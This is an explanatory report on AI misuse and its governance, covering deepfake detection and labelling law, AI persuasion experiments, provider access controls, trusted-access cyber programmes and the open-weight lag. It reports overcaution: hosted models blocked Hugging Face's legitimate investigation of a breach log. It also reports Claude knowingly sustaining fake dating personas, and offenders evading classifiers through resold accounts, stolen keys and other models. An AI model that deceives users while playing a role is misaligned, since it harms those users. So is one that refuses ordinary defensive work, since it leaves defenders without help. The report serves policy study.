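A false depiction hurts the person it shows and anyone who acts on it. It may also hurt people who never see it, if genuine recordings stop counting as evidence. Nobody has measured these harms well. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. The recording's effect on the result is unknown, because the election can't be rerun without it.

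One technical response is the watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. Before choosing each word, the model uses the previous word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then favours the green ones. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage, give or take 7. The odds of that person reaching 140 are below one in ten million, so a passage with 140 green words is almost certainly the model's.

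If a paraphrasing tool scrambles the pattern in half of the words, the green count falls to about 120. An innocent writer will reach that count about once in 350 passages, so treating it as proof will lead to false accusations, but a stricter test will miss the paraphrased text.

Image watermarks are tiny changes to the pixels. They survive some cropping and compression, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed them by adding random noise to a picture and having another AI model redraw it. Someone running an open-weight generator can switch the watermark off.

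Provenance data is a record attached to a file, showing how the file was made and edited. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically, which makes later tampering detectable. But the record is easily lost, because screenshots don't include it and many platforms remove it. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms in 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it put the notice in the video's description. Signatures can also be wrong. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken.

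Detectors are AI models trained on real and fake examples to recognise the traces that generators leave. They work without the cooperation of whoever made the file, but they do badly on fakes from generators they weren't trained on. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of performance was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets.

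Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are fake and a detector is right 95% of the time. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 real images, so about five in six of its alarms are false. That is tolerable if a journalist checks each alarm, but not if a platform deletes everything the detector flags. Provenance data seems more useful for letting an honest photographer or news agency prove that a picture is genuine.

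### Labelling rules and their side effects

The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to use labels or digital watermarks to make clear when people are seeing AI imagery or talking to a chatbot, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Companies that supply generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Deepfakes in satire and art need only a discreet notice. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission had proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so hidden marks may be slower to appear in older tools.

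China's rules, in force since September 2025, give platforms a larger role. Companies that provide AI generators must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. They must also mark unlabeled content as suspected AI if it shows signs of being synthetic. This can catch some of the fakes that people don't label themselves, but it relies on the same fallible detectors.

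Labels change what people believe, though not always in the right direction. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans, and every label they tried reduced belief in the claims the images supported. But a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Altay and Gilardi (2024) put an "AI-generated" label on news headlines in an experiment with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Readers rated the labelled headlines as less accurate even when they were true, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. So newsrooms that honestly label their routine use of AI will lose some trust even when their stories are accurate.

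General warnings have a similar drawback. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them doubt real political videos without making them any better at spotting fake ones. Specific warnings can have too little effect. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), people watched a fake confession to a crime after being told it was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still let the video influence their judgement of guilt.

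Labeling what is wrong with a post is therefore more useful than labeling how it was made. But a fact-checker has to write the first kind of label, which no generator can add automatically.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

More than half of US states have laws against deceptive deepfakes in elections. California's were among the strictest, and a federal judge struck down two of them in August 2025. The first let people sue over deceptive election content and required parodies to carry a label. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a spoof advertisement with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice, argued that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen. The judge had earlier called this law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The second law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The judge struck it down because federal law generally shields platforms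 from liability for what their users post.

The main obstacle is that the First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. A law that singles out speech by its content usually has to serve a compelling purpose in the least restrictive way available. Political speech gets the most protection. The judge thought the candidates could answer a fake with more speech, which is reasonable when a video appears months before the vote but much less so when it appears the night before and they have little time to respond.

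Narrower rules have worked better. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent New Hampshire voters calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, which is an offence regardless of anyone's political opinions. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, so even a blatant case may not end in a conviction.

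Intimate-image laws are easier to defend in court because they protect a particular person's privacy and the images add little to public debate. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images. Bans on the tools used to make fake ones are harder to defend. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's new nudification law, and Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that the law is so broad that xAI is probably right, however bad the apps are. If the courts agree, states could still punish the people who make and publish the images.

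### How persuasive is AI?

AI persuasion can harm people by changing their minds with false claims, or by making a few paid operators look like a large group of people. Researchers have measured the first effect well in experiments but hardly at all in everyday life.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models set up to persuade them. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and control groups had no persuasive conversation.

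A conversation with a model changed people's opinions 41–52% more than a short written message from the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Using personal details added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average, although tailoring roughly tripled clicks in the phishing study described earlier. Getting someone to open an email is probably a different problem from changing their opinion.

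Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and those initially opposed by about 26, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less truthful, so a political campaign that cares only about winning has a reason to accept the errors. Persuasion training also made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, which limits what the big companies' safeguards can prevent.

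Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. A 4-point shift is several times the usual effect of a television advertisement, but a likely Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale will still vote for Trump.

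The larger doubt is whether voters would have these conversations at all. The participants were paid, and most people ignore political messages when they can. In a review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman (2018) estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Chatbots could avoid this problem if people choose to ask them about politics. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would then reach a more willing audience than campaigns usually have.

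Evidence from actual elections is reassuring so far, but thin. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that they changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. But these counts leave out private conversations with chatbots, where the experiments found the largest effects.

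Official party bodies openly used deepfakes in the US midterm campaign. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a video of an AI-made Chuck Schumer speaking words that the real senator had said in an interview with a news outlet. A small label disclosed the AI, so a labelling law would have changed little. The vote took place on 3 November 2026, but a sound estimate of how AI affected the results is unlikely before 2027, because the states' turnout records and the large academic surveys take months to appear.

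Telling people that an argument came from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy, which moved their views by nearly 10 points on average. The effect was about the same whether the messages were attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody. Rules that require political chatbots to disclose who pays for them, and platforms to remove networks of fake accounts, look more promising than AI labels. They would also restrict less speech, because they don't regulate the argument itself.

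## Can AI companies prevent misuse by controlling who uses their models?

Payment checks and takedown rules mostly apply after someone has used AI to do harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can act earlier, because every request passes through its systems. Its safeguards stop many careless offenders and slow some skilled ones, but a determined offender can switch to another account or model. The safeguards also catch honest users, especially people whose work resembles crime.

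### From sign-up to ban

The criminal from the hospital example would need an account before he could use a commercial model to help with the break-in. Ordinary accounts usually require little proof of identity, though some companies, including Anthropic, refuse customers from whole countries. Checks are stricter for people who want fewer restrictions on the model. For example, OpenAI requires individuals who apply to its security programme to have a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity.

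AI companies set usage rules for account holders. These rules won't deter a criminal, but they let the company close his account without proving a crime. OpenAI's rules for security customers forbid even legitimate techniques if the customer doesn't have permission to test the system. A model usually can't check whether a hospital, for example, has given permission to test its system, so it has to rely on what the user writes.

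Even if the model doesn't refuse, a separate program called a classifier may scan the conversation and either block it or pass it to another model. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, it diverted some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The company expected to divert some legitimate security work too.

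Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer who used Claude to get goods to Russian customers despite European trade controls. Much of the work was price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which looked mundane individually.

If investigators decide that a customer has broken the rules, they close the account and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. Anthropic also shares its findings with governments and other partners "when relevant", which leaves it much discretion over which cases to report.

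### What the companies catch, and what they can't count

The most useful cases in the companies' threat reports are those where a control failed. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as most of the people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio also hired real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't. Its instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Refusals were almost useless against the fraud, and Anthropic had to look across accounts to see it.

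OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a Cambodian network posed as a dating agency to attract young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models for different steps. A single company may therefore see only a small part of a crime, which is a good reason to share findings with competitors.

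Larger samples can also be hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the likely damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent everyone the company banned for hacking.

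The most worrying finding is that dangerous users often look ordinary. The user with the maximum risk score, who ran an espionage campaign against several governments, used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk users tried. This user stood out by having the model link the techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself, so a detector that counts suspicious techniques could easily rank the wrong people first.

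None of these reports can show how much misuse the companies miss. A company that bans 900 of 1,000 offenders would publish the same number as one that bans 900 of 9,000. Anthropic says its published cases are notable rather than typical. It also found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of illicit copying. That may mean that the stronger safeguards on these models work, or that the offenders who got past them went unnoticed. A better test would be to have outsiders pose as offenders and count how many the company catches, though the outsiders would need legal protection.

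### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The detector therefore flags 900 users correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so most flags are false, as with rare deepfakes. Only about one in twelve flagged users is malicious, and the detector misses another 100 malicious users.

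Automatic bans would therefore affect about eleven innocent people for every offender. Human review helps a great deal. The table compares human review with a far more precise detector, assuming that reviewers judge 95% of flagged users correctly, whether guilty or innocent.

| Rule | Offenders banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everyone the detector flags | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
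| Ban only if a reviewer agrees | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Ban automatically, with a false-flag rate of 0.001% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Reviewers still ban 500 innocent people, so users need a way to appeal. At 20 minutes a case, checking 10,899 flags takes about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. A large company can easily afford that once a year. If the detector produces that many new flags every week, the company needs about 90 full-time reviewers.

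It makes sense for companies to match the penalty to how certain they are that someone is misusing the model. Blocking one request does little harm if the detector is wrong, and asking for identification does somewhat more. A ban can take away a tool someone uses for work, so a person should usually review the case first.

Some honest users will also be falsely flagged more often than others. If 50,000 honest users work in security and the detector flags 10% of them, they account for 5,000 of the 9,999 false flags despite being only 0.5% of users. A second detector may not help them much, since the work that set off the first is likely to set off the second.

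### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems and stole credentials. The security team wanted to use AI models to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the commercial models the team tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus was one of those models.

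The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves. That is sensible for a technology company, but a small hospital probably has neither the hardware nor the staff to do this.

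The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI's models, including one it had not released. Identity checks and account bans apply to customers, so they could not have prevented this attack. They still matter for the response, and OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to The Record.

One incident isn't enough to establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders, but the industry took it seriously. Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, and adds that the Trump administration had made limits on hacking capabilities a condition of releasing the American models. So the companies may not be free to loosen their safeguards for everyone.

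### Trusted access for verified defenders

Trusted access gives verified users capabilities that the public can't have. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. The company warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

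About 50 partners joined at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It chose those whose software would cause the most damage if successfully attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce access, and it can protect a small hospital indirectly if the hospital's software supplier is a partner.

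Governments have influenced who can use AI models. US officials reportedly urged that large banks be allowed to test Claude Mythos, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. The EU's cybersecurity agency learned in June that it would not get access, Security Point Break (2026) reported. That month the US government also put export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not restore global access to Fable for about two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A European hospital that relied on Fable could have lost access even if it had followed every rule.

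OpenAI and Anthropic both now take applications for their cybersecurity programmes. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for everyday defence and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

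| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations for any tier; individuals for Defense Access | Organisations for either tier; individuals for Blue |
| What applicants must show | Who they are, what security work they do and how they protect their access | Identity, intended use and, for organisations, security expertise |
| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | OpenAI |
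| Who is left out | Individuals, from the upper two tiers; organisations Anthropic can't verify | Individuals, from Red; people under 18 or in unsupported regions |

Companies can exclude applicants for reasons that have little to do with their honesty. Anthropic considers whether someone could force a customer to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed identity check. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

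Axios called the two companies cybersecurity's kingmakers, since a security firm without access may be unable to match a rival that has it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The companies also have a commercial interest in the arrangement, because it lets them charge for a model they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. An independent body could set the admission criteria and hear appeals, but it would need the technical knowledge to judge applications and enough staff to handle them quickly.

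The programmes are also small compared with the need. In June Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. One way to reach more of them is to give them only the model's finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an approach in which a business can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give the model other instructions. This looks like a good compromise for routine repairs. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because investigators in the middle of an attack need to ask questions that no existing product is designed to answer.

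### When a head start is long enough

Early access protects people only if defenders finish their repairs in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this as a race in which a defender has to deploy its protection before skilled attackers get an equivalent model and before the developer releases the original to everyone.

In Commey's model, defenders deploy at a constant average rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. A defender wins by deploying before attackers find a substitute and before the private period of τ years ends. The chance of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers need about 1.05 years on average. With a private period of six months, a defender that needs three months on average wins about 74% of the time, while one that needs a year wins only about 32% of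 the time. Slow repairs can therefore remove most of the benefit of a head start, and Anthropic says checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

Withholding the model may hold back defenders outside the programme more than skilled attackers, because the same baseline assumes that these defenders take longer to find a substitute, about 1.43 years. Commey still does not conclude that companies should release everything, because opportunistic criminals have few other ways to get such a model and would gain nearly its full benefit from a public release. The rates are assumptions, and the best policy changes with them.

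### Resold accounts, other models and added tools

Checks on customers fail when someone else is using the account. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking that customer's identity more carefully would not have stopped them.

Resellers cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator returned within days. The platform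 then used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant any harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines.

In another case, the safeguards limited the help a user could get. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, though it has an interest in saying so. Still, restricting a user to weaker models is useful even if the user keeps trying.

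Classifiers did much less to restrict two projects on venoms and toxins. Classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. No classifier can reliably identify which one a skilled user intends to make. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer such capabilities is through programmes for verified users. Verification can establish where a scientist works, which is useful evidence, but a state weapons programme can also employ scientists at a respectable institute.

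The offender can also stop using hosted models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) judges that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open-weight models some months behind the best closed ones.

A weaker model can also become more capable after its release without any change to the model itself (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). More computing power at the time of use lets a model try more approaches to a problem, and one small open-weight model matched larger reasoning models this way. Tools help too. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with programs for reading and testing code, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Restricted data, such as a government's list of undisclosed flaws, could add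 abilities that the developer cannot test.

This weakens any control that depends on what a model could do when its developer tested it. A company might correctly judge a model too weak to need strict access checks, and then a customer might connect it to tools that make it dangerous. Goemans and colleagues still want developers to test and restrict their models, but they would add monitoring after release, and rules for cloud companies and for the systems customers build. They also want society to be better prepared for attacks that get through.

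### What the checks cost in privacy

Each way of evading the controls gives companies a reason to collect more information. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires checks on a user's account and institution, and enough stored data to spot misuse. Its security programme already requires customers without an exemption to let it retain their data, and by default staff may review conversations that its software flags. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control, which would reduce the risk of a leak from its own systems.

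In the example with 10 million users, reviewers have to look into the accounts of about 10,000 innocent people to find 900 offenders. Those accounts could contain conversations about medical questions, legal problems or unpublished research. A company can limit the intrusion by showing only the flagged passages, but the dating-app case shows why reviewers would often need to see more.

AI companies can also use monitoring for purposes other than stopping misuse. Anthropic notes that researchers accidentally reveal secrets to its models, and that these secrets can help governments prepare for threats. That may be true of secrets about a covert weapons programme, but an honest foreign laboratory could reasonably respond by keeping its work off American models.

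Hugging Face found that running GLM-5.2 itself also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. A hospital investigating a break-in would face a harder choice. It could send logs that may contain patient records to an AI company that stores them, or use a weaker model on its own computers, where no provider watches for misuse.

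## Should dangerous capabilities be kept from spreading, or should society adapt to them?

An AI company can ban a criminal from its model, but the ban achieves little if he can download another that is nearly as good. Governments could try to keep such models away from criminals, a policy called nonproliferation. Or they could work on resilience, which means preparing society to resist and recover from attacks by people who already have such models. Most people in this debate want some of each, but they disagree about how long restriction can last and how much freedom and useful research are worth giving up to prolong it.

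### Chips, weights and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in detail for nonproliferation. They expect AI to make it much easier for terrorists to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. Governments already restrict access to enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar restrictions on AI chips, model weights and what the public can get a model to do.

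Chips are the easiest of these to track, because they are physical objects and the most capable models need large numbers of them. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its own location by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch itself off if it was in a prohibited country.

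The aim for model weights is security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee, though not a superpower. Keeping out the best state spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers that US companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing weights may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival state, because it makes them available to terrorists too. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

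Safeguards would cover the models the public can still use. Companies would combine refusals, filters and identity checks, so an attacker who got past one would still face the others. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that the threat is real but doubts that restriction can contain it for long. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever models are most capable at the time, which few organisations can build because the cost of the best model keeps rising. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to restrict a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The cost of matching such an ability falls quickly,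 so more and more people can afford it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first model with this ability costs $100 million to train and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Training such a model would cost $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and about $140,000 after six. A rule covering every project above $10 million would work for just over two years. Lowering the limit to $1 million would keep the rule working for only about two more years, and the rule would then cover many more people who have no interest in weapons.

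Toner makes the same point with uranium. If engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb from less uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of it. AI has developed that way, unlike nuclear technology. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier models' performance within a year or less.

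In Toner's view, restrictions can provide an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Governments can lengthen it by delaying a capability's spread or by forecasting it earlier so that defenders start sooner. Toner therefore supports some restrictions, including keeping new frontier models private for months or years. She also thinks chip controls could limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

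This is closer to the opposing view than the title suggests. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to keep dangerous models from spreading indefinitely, but they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. If both sides are trying to gain time, much depends on how long a delay they can achieve.

### How long the buffer is now

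The 2026 estimates all measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, but they use different tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many public benchmarks into an index of general ability. On that index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

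*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking.

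Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed evidence from real software to find the first documented case of each kind of system finding or confirming flaws without human help. Open-weight models reached this point about 10 months after the first system of any kind if most results had to be correct, and about 14 months after if results had to be as reliable as an expert's.

| What the evaluators measured | Who measured it | How far behind open-weight models were |
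|---|---|---|
| General ability on public benchmarks | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Combined hacking benchmarks (October 2026) | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Documented use on real software | Lbath and colleagues | About 10 months, or 14 at expert accuracy |

Lbath and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds, because a result counts only after someone has used a model to produce it and published it. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

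Benchmark estimates of how far open models lag can also be too low. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to the public tests. Epoch's index also leaves out models that leading companies have not released. The best open model doesn't always keep up, either. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, significantly below the newest frontier models.

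These figures don't measure how long an attacker must wait. A spy agency may steal a closed model's weights, and a gang can use a stolen or resold account on the day a model comes out. Other attackers will wait longer, because they need hardware and skill as well as the weights. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder, whereas a real attacker has to choose a target and stay hidden.

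Attacks on newly disclosed flaws had not noticeably sped up by mid-2026. Lbath and colleagues found that in every year since 2022, when attackers exploited a flaw soon after its disclosure, the US government typically added it to a public list of exploited flaws within two to five days. But their 2026 figures stop in mid-July, before GLM-5.3 came out, so they don't cover any attacks that used it.

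Even a correct estimate of the buffer is of little use unless it is compared with the time defenders need. In one large disclosure programme, the median time software makers took to fix a reported flaw has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. A four-month buffer is enough for a typical repair, but leaves customers almost no time to install it.

### When withholding a model delays the wrong people

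The head-start formula described earlier covers only defenders who get a model early. To include everyone else, Commey compares four complete policies. A company can keep its model under its own control, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

The table lists the main variables. A substitute is any other way to get the same capability, such as theft, a resold account or a rival's model.

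| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute | 0.95 per year |
| λ_D | Rate at which ordinary defenders find a substitute | 0.70 per year |
| q_S, q_D | How much capability the model adds for attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic criminals | 0.02 under company control, 0.24 if published with safeguards |
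| b | Yearly benefits such as privacy and competition | 0.08 under company control, 0.34 if published with safeguards |
| I | One-time loss because nobody can recall published weights | 0 under company control, 0.38 if published with safeguards |
| ρ | Rate at which future gains and harms count for less | 0.35 per year |

If the company withholds the model, the chance that a skilled attacker still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λ_S t). For a defender it is e^(−λ_D t). Publication would have given both of them the model immediately, so these are also the chances that withholding is still depriving each of them of it. Withholding delays defenders more when

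e^(−λ_D t) > e^(−λ_S t).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −t, which reverses the inequality, gives λ_D < λ_S. Withholding therefore delays defenders more than attackers, at any date, whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Adding up the lost access over all future years gives the same condition. With a discount rate of ρ, each group's total loss is 1/(λ + ρ), which is smaller for the group that finds substitutes faster.

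The first case below, which uses the baseline rates, might describe foreign spies who can steal weights and small hospitals that can't get into an access programme. The second case, also Commey's, could describe an isolated extremist group and large software companies that can easily get a similar model from another supplier.

| Case | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Attackers still without the capability after a year | Defenders still without it after a year |
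|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 39% | 50% |
| λ_S = 0.20, λ_D = 1.50 | 5 years | 8 months | 82% | 22% |

In the first case, withholding the model denies it to more of the defenders than of the attackers. In the second, withholding it is a good way to hold back the attackers.

A company could still be right to withhold the model in the first case. The condition assumes that the capability is equally useful to both groups, and if it is much more useful for attack, publication can help attackers more even though they find substitutes faster. It also leaves out the opportunistic criminals whom a public release would help. The complete model therefore scores each policy by its total welfare,

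W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I,

where H is the yearly harm. H consists of m plus the harm that skilled attackers do, which grows with their advantage over defenders.

With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first, narrowly ahead of publishing it immediately with safeguards. Permanent company control comes third and minimally restricted publication last. But when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, each policy was best in some of them. Permanent control was best in 18%, a share that ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the values could vary. These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions and are not the chances that a policy is right.

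The model is more useful as a list of what a company should find out before it withholds or publishes. Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers or ordinary defenders take to find a substitute. The open-weight lag can't replace those measurements, because a new open model shortens the wait for both groups, at least for those with the hardware to run it.

### How to test for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it. An evaluator specifies the threat, identifies the risk and defences that exist without the model, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds. The evaluator also asks how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states any assumptions.

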